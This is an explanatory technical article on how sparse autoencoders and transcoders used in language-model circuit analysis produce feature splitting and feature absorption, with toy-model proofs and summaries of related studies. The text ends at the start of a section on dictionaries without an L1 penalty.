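# Feature absorption, feature splitting and seed instability in sparse dictionaries, and their effect on circuit analysis

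## Sparse dictionaries and the circuit analyses built on them

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a language model's internal activity, which it approximates at any moment as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers train dictionaries hoping that each direction will correspond to something a person can name. In circuit analysis, they then trace how these directions influence one another to produce a particular output, so any flaw in the directions also affects the trace.

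*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains feature absorption with the example of a dictionary unit that fires on words beginning with S, and is labeled accordingly, but is silent on "short". Another unit, specific to "short", has taken over part of the general unit's direction and fires in its place. In a task that depends on first letters, the circuit for "short" will therefore have no "starts with S" node. A researcher may well be wrong to conclude from this that the model did not represent the first letter, or that it reached its answer by some other route.

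A feature is a concept or direction that the model represents, while a latent is one learned unit of a dictionary. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which obscures the difference shown by the "short" example.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants, these vectors form a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

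$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block (Attn) moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Since both only add to the residual stream, a researcher can ask how much each contributed to a later layer's input.

Most neurons, the individual coordinates inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have turned to studying directions in the activation space instead. They hypothesize that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. A further hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space can have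 only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading along one direction then also picks up any overlapping feature that is present. This interference is tolerable when few features are present at once.

Neither hypothesis is established for large models. Barez and colleagues list representations that directions describe poorly. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition when perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons.

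### The dictionary and its training

The standard dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the activations at one place in the model. It has an encoder, a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent. The matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ when it fires. There are many more latents than dimensions in the activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and its dictionaries still left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

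Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. They penalize the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) instead. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without turning any latents off, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate.

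The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be strongly active. TopK dictionaries avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate threshold for each latent, setting activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU reconstructs best at a given sparsity, though such gains do not reliably carry over to the tasks people want dictionaries for. All three designs limit the number of active latents, through either a penalty or a hard cap.

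An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP computes one from the other. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents can be used in place of the MLP's computation.

The cross-layer transcoder goes a step further. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

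$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. A concept that persists through ten layers no longer needs ten latents, which makes the circuits shorter. The price is a separate decoder for every pair of layers. Barez and colleagues put the training cost for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, at roughly 3,800 hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

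### From dictionary to circuit account

After a dictionary is trained, a person or a language model labels its latents by looking at the texts on which each one fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition problems against every possible two-digit sum and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled a latent "the sum ends in 5" because of what tended to follow it in ordinary text, when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

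The next step is to build an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's reconstructions replace the MLPs. This model only roughly approximates the original. With their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. For the prompt under study, they therefore freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values and add back the dictionary's reconstruction error. The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but they acknowledge that it may use different mechanisms.

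The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes that carry the missing part of each reconstruction. An edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of the source times the strength of its linear connection to the target. The edges into a latent add up to its input before thresholding (leaving aside constant bias terms), so the graph splits that input among its sources. Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. Usually they are a nuisance. For one garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

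A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. At the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researcher sorts them into supernodes, which are groups of latents with the same role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing an invented acronym, "DAG", for the National Digital Analytics Group. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so the researcher groups the three into one supernode. The written account then describes paths between supernodes, in which "Digital" leads to "say D in this position", which leads to "say DAG".

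The last step is intervention. In an ablation, a researcher sets a latent or other component to zero, or to its average value, reruns the model and measures the change in the output. For a component $a$, an input $x$ and a measure $m$ of the output, such as the difference in log-probability between two answers, the effect is $m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a=0)) - m(x)$. Ameisen and colleagues more often reverse the sign of a whole supernode. When they did this to "Digital" and to "Analytics", the "say DA" supernode weakened each time, as the graph predicted. This test is coarse because they changed many latents together and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse further on.

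Marks and colleagues, whose circuits consist of SAE latents and error nodes, also test the circuit as a whole. They set everything outside the circuit $C$ to its average value and compute its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the behaviour. To keep hand annotation manageable in one case study, on verb agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold for inclusion until 86 nodes were left. That circuit scored 0.21. The account a person can read may thus cover a modest share of what the model does.

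Software now does most of this work. The Python package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders and runs the interventions. Grouping latents into supernodes was the last step to be automated. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered the groupings they needed, and annotating a single graph could take a researcher one or two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to describe each latent and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. In a test on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is Texas, the pipeline found a supernode for that step in 97. On arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

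Other systems group units using different evidence. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, apply fixed rules to how latents respond across related prompts. They checked the resulting labels with 45,596 interventions in four factual domains and report the predicted effects in all four. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters units by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they affect, though a person still picks the number of clusters. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues) uses a team of language-model agents to answer plain-language questions by following paths through the graph. All of these systems use previously trained latents except ADAG, whose experiments use raw neurons.

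Researchers can check a dictionary's latents against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled activations without using the dictionary. For example, a probe for words that start with S consists of a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w\cdot h + b$ is high when the activation $h$ comes from such a word and low otherwise. If the probe responds strongly to "short" and the "starts with S" latent does not, the latent is suspect. Probes cannot discover concepts that nobody thought to label. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

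### Upstream errors

An upstream error is a distortion that training introduces into the dictionary and that affects every later step that uses the dictionary. It can leave a node out of the circuit or put a wrong one in, and a single case of absorption can do both. For example, when absorption leaves the graph for a prompt containing "short" without a "starts with S" latent, the latent that does appear on "short" will probably have a label about that word, even though its edges also carry information about the first letter.

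It can also divide one node into several, as with the three "digital" latents. Whether this is an error depends on the question being studied. The division adds unnecessary nodes to an analysis of the acronym, but it might be useful to someone studying capitalisation.

Error nodes offer little protection against absorption, because they record what the dictionary failed to reconstruct and absorption need not harm reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a two-feature case in which reconstruction is perfect at any degree of absorption. The contributions in the graph still add up to the correct total, but the absorbed feature's contribution is assigned to the wrong latent.

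### What a dictionary is for

How serious an upstream error is depends on what we take a dictionary to be. On one view, it is a list of the model's true features. Barez and colleagues formalise this view by assuming that activations arise as $h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$, where $D^*$ is the true dictionary, $z^*$ the true activations and $\epsilon$ some noise. Training succeeds if it recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to reordering and rescaling. On this view, the latent's failure to activate on "short" is a mistake. Many latents are easy to interpret, and some change the model's behaviour in the expected way when researchers manipulate them, which supports the view. However, the classical guarantees of recovery require directions that are close to perpendicular, and those in a large language model probably are not. Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed also contain partly different latents.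 Shi and colleagues also found that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

The other view treats a dictionary as one useful decomposition among many, and Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their latents this way. Ameisen and colleagues come close to this view when they say that interpretable concepts exist at several levels of abstraction, and that an analyst may want different levels at different times. On this view, a latent for "short" is no more false than a latent for "starts with S", and an account built from either is judged by whether it predicts the results of interventions without misleading the reader about the rest. This standard is more forgiving, but two dictionaries may yield different circuits for the same prompt that both pass the coarse tests now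 in use. Someone who wants to know how the model produced its answer must then explain in what sense both circuits are right.

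## Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size

Changing the number of latents is the simplest way to get two different dictionaries from the same activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a one-layer language model with a 512-neuron MLP. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, contained one latent for base64, a format that writes binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contained three, and one of 16,384 contained many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

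Together the three latents covered roughly the same tokens as the original. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They worked out that it fires on base64 strings that encode readable text. The latents also differ in their effect on the model's output. The digit latent gives less support to a digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The model evidently treats digits and letters differently here, and the 512-latent dictionary was too coarse to show it.

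Bricken and colleagues followed the latents for mathematical and scientific prose across the three dictionary sizes and found that latents both split and merged as the dictionaries grew. The family tree suggested by the word "splitting" is therefore a little too neat.

### Detecting a split

A plainer example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In a layer-0 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, *A is for Absorption* identifies two that align with a probe for words starting with L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A small enough dictionary would presumably have a single "starts with L" latent instead, though the paper does not show one. Its test for splitting needs only one dictionary.

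The test uses k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that read only $k$ latents. The researchers first train a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, train a new probe on those alone, and compute its F1 score on held-out tokens:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here the precision $P$ is the fraction of flagged tokens that really start with L, and the recall $R$ is the fraction of L tokens that the probe flags. The researchers then add one more latent and repeat, up to $k=15$. If a single latent covers the concept, adding a second barely raises F1, as happened for the letter N. For L, F1 jumped between $k=1$ and $k=2$, because a probe that uses only the lowercase latent misses the uppercase words. The researchers count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, a threshold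 they chose after seeing that clear splits produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. By this measure, the sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries split letters more often.

Like any probe, this one needs a labelled concept, so we cannot use it to survey a whole dictionary or find out what else changes when a dictionary grows.

### New latents and redivided ones

A larger dictionary might contain only finer versions of what a smaller one already has, or it might also contain information that the smaller one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated the two cases in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a technique they call stitching. They insert a latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. They call the latent novel if the error falls, because it adds information that was missing. They call it a reconstruction latent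 if the error rises, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all this way, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They compare a latent's decoder direction with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary and call the latent novel if the highest similarity is below 0.7. This cutoff is a rule of thumb, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

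Leask and colleagues ran most of their experiments on eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and adding them all to the smallest cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent fires, the error rises by 0.59 in the smallest dictionary and by 0.29 in the second-smallest. When they compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents passed the 0.7 similarity threshold, so the difference in size probably accounts for most of the novel latents.

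The other 879 latents represent information the smaller dictionary already captured, but divide it differently. To swap them in without double-counting, Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds the threshold and exchange each linked group as a whole. These exchanges nearly always lowered L0, meaning that the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer latents active at once, as the sparsity penalty encourages.

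Some of the groups looked like combinations rather than splits, because one latent of the larger dictionary resembled several latents of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the blue square. The larger dictionary is sparser in its use of latents, but it has no latent for "blue" alone.

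### Taking latents apart

If some latents in a large dictionary combine simpler features, it should be possible to separate those features. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the model's activations. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents. The second had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and one for rugby into meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland.

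To test whether such decompositions are meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from a list of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary latents and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE lost little accuracy. So the "Einstein" latent is approximately a sum of latents that a small dictionary also finds.

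The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be training noise or information specific to Einstein. The meta-latents are not basic units either, because the meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary with a chosen size. A larger one might well split "scientists" into physicists and chemists.

The model may also represent some combinations separately. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics, and thought the L1 penalty was only part of the explanation. If the model represented "the" and "physics" independently, it could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words found in physics. A direction for the combination lets it predict the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text more precisely. This is a good reason to expect some combined features in the model,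 but it isn't enough to identify which of the hundreds of latents correspond to them.

### Whether any size is right

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return and smaller dictionaries summarise. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no size of SAE yields a canonical set, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations, which can be broken down further. Their GPT-2 dictionaries show no natural stopping point. Each doubling of the number of latents reduced the reconstruction error, from 2.72 at the smallest size to 1.14 at the largest, with a smaller gain each time. L0 hardly changed after the first two doublings.

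*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a theoretical result that goes further against the conjecture. It analyses the L1 objective without assuming anything about how the data arose, and shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active. A latent for all base64 therefore cannot coexist with one for readable text in base64, whatever the model represents, so a split is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept. As the dictionary widens, it keeps refining until every ray in the data has its own latent. A ray is a set of activations that point in exactly the same direction and differ only in strength. With unlimited latents, the dictionary would be close to a list of its training data. Dorrell derives this limit from a version of the problem that needs at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ activations. For the 8 billion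 activations that Bricken and colleagues used, that is about $3\times10^{19}$ latents, so we can infer little from the limit about dictionaries of the sizes people train.

There is evidence for the conjecture at those sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. They prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list will still approximately recover the most common features, provided the dictionary has the right sparsity. A larger dictionary also recovers some rarer ones. If they are right, latents should persist as dictionaries grow, and a general latent that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary has room for both it and the latents it split into.

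They tested these predictions with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents at size 4K had a match in all five larger dictionaries. In three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), the dictionaries recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some general latents did disappear and come back.

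This is the best evidence so far that splitting is partly an effect of intermediate dictionary size. It may not apply to circuit analysis, because Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, while researchers trace circuits through the layers of models that generate text. Their theorems also exclude dictionaries with nearly parallel directions, but Bricken and colleagues found that related latents have quite similar directions. And the theory caps the number of active latents without penalizing those below the cap, so a "blue square" latent has no sparsity benefit until the cap is reached. Under an L1 penalty, it can reduce the penalty on every blue square. This difference may explain much of the disagreement with Dorrell.

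In practice, people choose a dictionary size by trial and error. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes on the task. When they used the best single latent as a classifier on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied across datasets. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image segmentation, compares expansion factors (latents per activation dimension) of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionaries had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest had fragmented latents and many that never fired, so the researchers chose 16. Trial and error is a reasonable way to get a usable dictionary, but it does not establish how many features the model has. As Shi and colleagues observe, a dictionary can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

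### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Days of the week do not fit well with the assumption, made in the debate so far, that a concept is a direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sets of sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a day, a year or a temperature. At layer 19 the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call concept manifolds. The days formed a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape has some bearing on what the model does.

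A circle of radius 1 in a plane shows why such a concept has no right number of latents. Four latents, one in each direction along two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at once. The circle can also be covered by $n$ evenly spaced latents, with only the nearest one active. The error is largest halfway between two neighbours, where it equals $\sin(\pi/n)$. This maximum squared is about 0.19 for 7 latents, 0.05 for 14 and 0.01 for 28. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter, and adding latents to this arrangement always reduces it further. The second arrangement is sparser, so training will tend towards it when there are spare latents.

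Bhalla and colleagues say that a dictionary captures a manifold when a small fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, and tiles the manifold when different latents cover different regions. They trained five kinds of SAE, each at two sizes, with 8 and 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and measured how many latents it takes to reconstruct each manifold. Adding latents kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies. The dictionaries had tiled the manifolds with overlapping and partly redundant latents. On the manifold of years, most of the dictionaries had latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others that encoded the decade.

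The experiment used only two dictionary sizes, so it does not show how the number of tiles grows with dictionary size. The idea that larger dictionaries divide a manifold into ever finer tiles is an inference from the geometry, though Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that manifolds might explain the continued splitting they saw.

Tiling also makes it hard to regroup the latents that represent one concept. Two latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so the similarity threshold used in stitching would class them as unrelated. In a small test with three latents for each of three manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity did not recover the groups. Statistics on which latents fire together, or rarely do, worked much better.

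### When a split misleads

Whether this counts as an error depends largely on what the analyst can see. *A is for Absorption* treats the two L latents as mostly harmless, since both are easy to recognise and a pair may be more useful than a single latent for some purposes. If together they fire on every word that starts with L, an analyst can add their activations to recover the general concept, and use a k-sparse probe with $k=2$ to confirm that little is missing. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in having dictionaries of several sizes, because a coarse one shows the broad categories of a model's behaviour and an analyst can then use a finer one to study the details.

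An analyst who finds one latent of a split concept may mistake it for the whole concept. Bricken and colleagues had studied one of the three base64 latents at length before they asked why it failed to fire on some base64 strings. They found the answer in the 512-latent dictionary. Someone with only the larger dictionary could easily have concluded that the model recognises base64 unreliably. Similarly, a researcher who ablates latent 7112 and finds that the model still names the first letter of "London" may conclude that the model has a second mechanism for the task, when latent 7657 represents the other half of the same concept. An attribution graph would not expose the mistake, because a graph for "lion" can lack the uppercase latent and still look complete.

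Dictionary size also complicates surveys that examine latents one at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests whether each latent's decoder direction has a specialised role in the model's computations, including attention. A smaller percentage of latents passed in Llama-3.1-8B (dictionary size 32,768) than in Gemma-2-9B (16,384). The paper offers splitting as one possible explanation, since each part of a divided concept carries only a fraction of the concept's weight and may fall below the test's threshold. It also notes that the larger dictionary could lower the percentage even if the two models had similar numbers of specialised latents.

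Combined latents mislead in another way. If the model handles colour and shape separately, a graph with a "blue square" node wrongly implies that the model has a single concept for blue squares, and it hides that the model uses the same "blue" for a blue circle. Finding the remaining parts doesn't help here, because all nine latents are combinations.

In all these cases, a careful analyst can use the labels to find the split. For example, the label "lowercase l" is a reason to look for an uppercase counterpart. Absorption, the harmful variant of splitting, is harder to notice because an analyst can't tell from the label "starts with S" that "short" is an exception.

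## Why training for sparsity produces feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent that appears to track a general concept does not fire on some instances of it. A more specific latent fires instead and adds the general concept's direction along with its own. The two features form a hierarchy in which the child ("short") occurs only with the parent ("starts with S"), though the parent is often present without it.

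Absorption resembles several other faults. After an ordinary split, such as the one between lowercase and uppercase L, the parts together still cover the concept. After absorption, all the "starts with S" latents together still miss "short", because the latent that covers it is labelled as a word. A polysemantic latent produces false positives because it fires on several unrelated concepts, whereas an absorbed parent latent can be right every time it fires. A noisy latent misses cases unpredictably, while an absorbed one tends to miss the same word repeatedly, even when the model represents the first letter clearly.

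*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes hedging, another source of noise that arises from hierarchies. A dictionary with too few latents to give every feature its own can lower its average error by mixing related features into one latent. The paper tested this with a single latent and two features, a parent and a child that was present a fifth of the time the parent was. The latent learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter of the child's, in both its encoder and decoder. When the child has its own latent, absorption replaces hedging. The parent latent's decoder then contains none of the child's direction, but its encoder subtracts it. A mismatch between encoder and decoder is therefore a symptom of absorption, though it can have other causes. Shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption brings hedging back.

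### A parent and a child in a toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *A is for Absorption* looks for the cause of absorption in synthetic activations whose features are known. The four features are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of the features present. One feature is present with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. The paper trains an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using an L1 penalty. When the features occur independently, each latent learns one feature perfectly.

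They then made one of the rare features a child of the common one, so that it occurred only when the common feature did, and kept its overall rate at 0.05. The parent latent still added the correct direction, but its encoder now had a negative weight on the child, and it fired only when the child was absent. The child latent fired at the right times but added both the parent and child directions. The latents for the two unrelated features were as clean as before. Only the pattern of co-occurrence had changed. The task was otherwise about as easy as it could be, with no superposition and a latent for every feature.

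The toy dictionary had exactly as many latents as features, which probably also helped it recover the independent features. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) had already argued that an L1 penalty favors latents for common combinations of features, even without a hierarchy. In Till's example, a dictionary with three latents leaves out a rare feature so that it can represent two common ones both separately and in combination. The encoder needs inhibitory weights to keep the two separate latents inactive when the features occur together. Representing a combination of independent features this way takes an extra latent, which the toy dictionary didn't have. A parent and child need no extra latent because the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's latent can represent the combination.

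### How the loss rewards absorption

*A is for Absorption* also gives a proof. Call the parent's direction $f_1$ and the child's $f_2$, and let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measure the degree of absorption, with 0 for none and 1 for full absorption. The two latents have the encoder directions $e_1, e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1, d_2$:

$$e_1=f_1-\delta f_2,\quad e_2=f_2,\qquad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1 .$$

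Suppose that features always occur at strength 1, and that the encoder has no bias terms and sets negative values to zero. If only the parent is present, the activation is $f_1$. The parent latent then has activation $e_1\cdot f_1=1$, the child latent has activation 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$, as it should be. If both are present, the activation is $f_1+f_2$, and the latents have activations

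$$z_1=(f_1-\delta f_2)\cdot(f_1+f_2)=1-\delta,\qquad z_2=f_2\cdot(f_1+f_2)=1 .$$

The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2 .$$

The child latent adds whatever the parent latent stops contributing, so the reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$. Only the sparsity penalty can differ between values of $\delta$.

That penalty is proportional to the total activation, which is $2-\delta$ when both features are present and 1 when only the parent is. If these cases have probabilities $p_{11}$ and $p_{10}$, the expected cost is

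$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the toy model, $p_{11}=0.05$ and $p_{10}=0.20$, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The parent latent then fires on 20% of inputs, although the parent feature is present in 25%.

The proof has a gap, because the child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is more than 1 whenever there is any absorption. Some of the saving might come from this extra length, which dictionaries usually don't allow. To remove this advantage, we can shrink $d_2$ to unit length and scale up $e_2$ to compensate. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the cost of an input with both features becomes

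$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This still falls as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$. In the toy model the expected penalty drops from 0.30 to about 0.27, which is nearly three fifths of the original reduction. Geometrically, the L1 penalty grows with the distance travelled along the decoder directions, and the diagonal from 0 to $f_1+f_2$ is shorter than the two sides combined.

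Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty more when a child feature has several parents. The word "short" starts with S, ends with T and has five letters. If the model represented these three properties and the word itself as perpendicular features of strength 1, four separate latents would add 4 to the penalty, while one latent for all four features would add $\sqrt4=2$.

A dictionary can absorb a parent feature only into a child feature that has its own latent. The words on which a "starts with S" latent fails to fire therefore depend on which words happen to have their own latents, which may be why the exceptions look arbitrary. This would also explain why wider dictionaries, which have room for more word-specific latents, show more absorption in real models.

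The proof covers only one family of weights, so it doesn't show where training will end up, but it does show that training will not stay at the correct dictionary. The sparsity penalty starts to fall as soon as $\delta$ increases from 0, with or without the correction for length, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum of the loss for any positive sparsity coefficient.

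The argument also applies to transcoders, which predict an MLP's output rather than reconstruct their own input. Suppose the parent contributes $g_1$ to an MLP output and the child contributes $g_2$. With the same encoders, and with decoder directions $g_1$ and $g_2+\delta g_1$, the transcoder predicts $g_1+g_2$ for every $\delta$. Training for sparsity therefore favors absorption in the transcoders used to build attribution graphs, just as it does in SAEs.

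### Partial absorption

Features in a real model presumably vary in strength, and few hierarchies are perfect. *A is for Absorption* tests both complications in the toy model. In one experiment the parent's strength varies. In the other, the child occurs with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent latent then often fires too weakly instead of falling silent, which the paper calls partial absorption. Sample inputs from the two experiments gave these activations:

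| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

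The first experiment matches the unit-length version of the proof with $\delta\approx0.78$. The child latent's activation should then be $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}\approx1.27$. The parent latent's activation should be the parent feature's strength minus 0.78, or 0 if that is negative, which gives 0.22, 0.12 and 0. At least in this case, training produced weights very close to the family assumed in the proof.

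Absorption stops short of $\delta=1$ because the child latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, even when the parent's strength changes. The dictionary can account for these changes by keeping the parent latent weakly active. This loses some sparsity, but less than representing the two features separately would.

The values in the second experiment correspond to a much smaller $\delta$ of about 0.32. Here the child latent wrongly adds roughly 0.3 of the parent whenever the child occurs alone. This error affects 5% of the child's occurrences, while absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on the other 95%, so a stronger penalty should produce more absorption. The effect can disappear when the features are less correlated. Chanin and colleagues found no distortion with two features and a latent for each when the second feature appeared in 20% of the inputs containing the first and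 10% of the others.

Partial absorption is easy to overlook because the parent latent still fires. A researcher who checks only whether it fires would accept activations of both 0.67 and 0.22, even though the parent feature is fully present in both cases.

### Dictionaries without an L1 penalty

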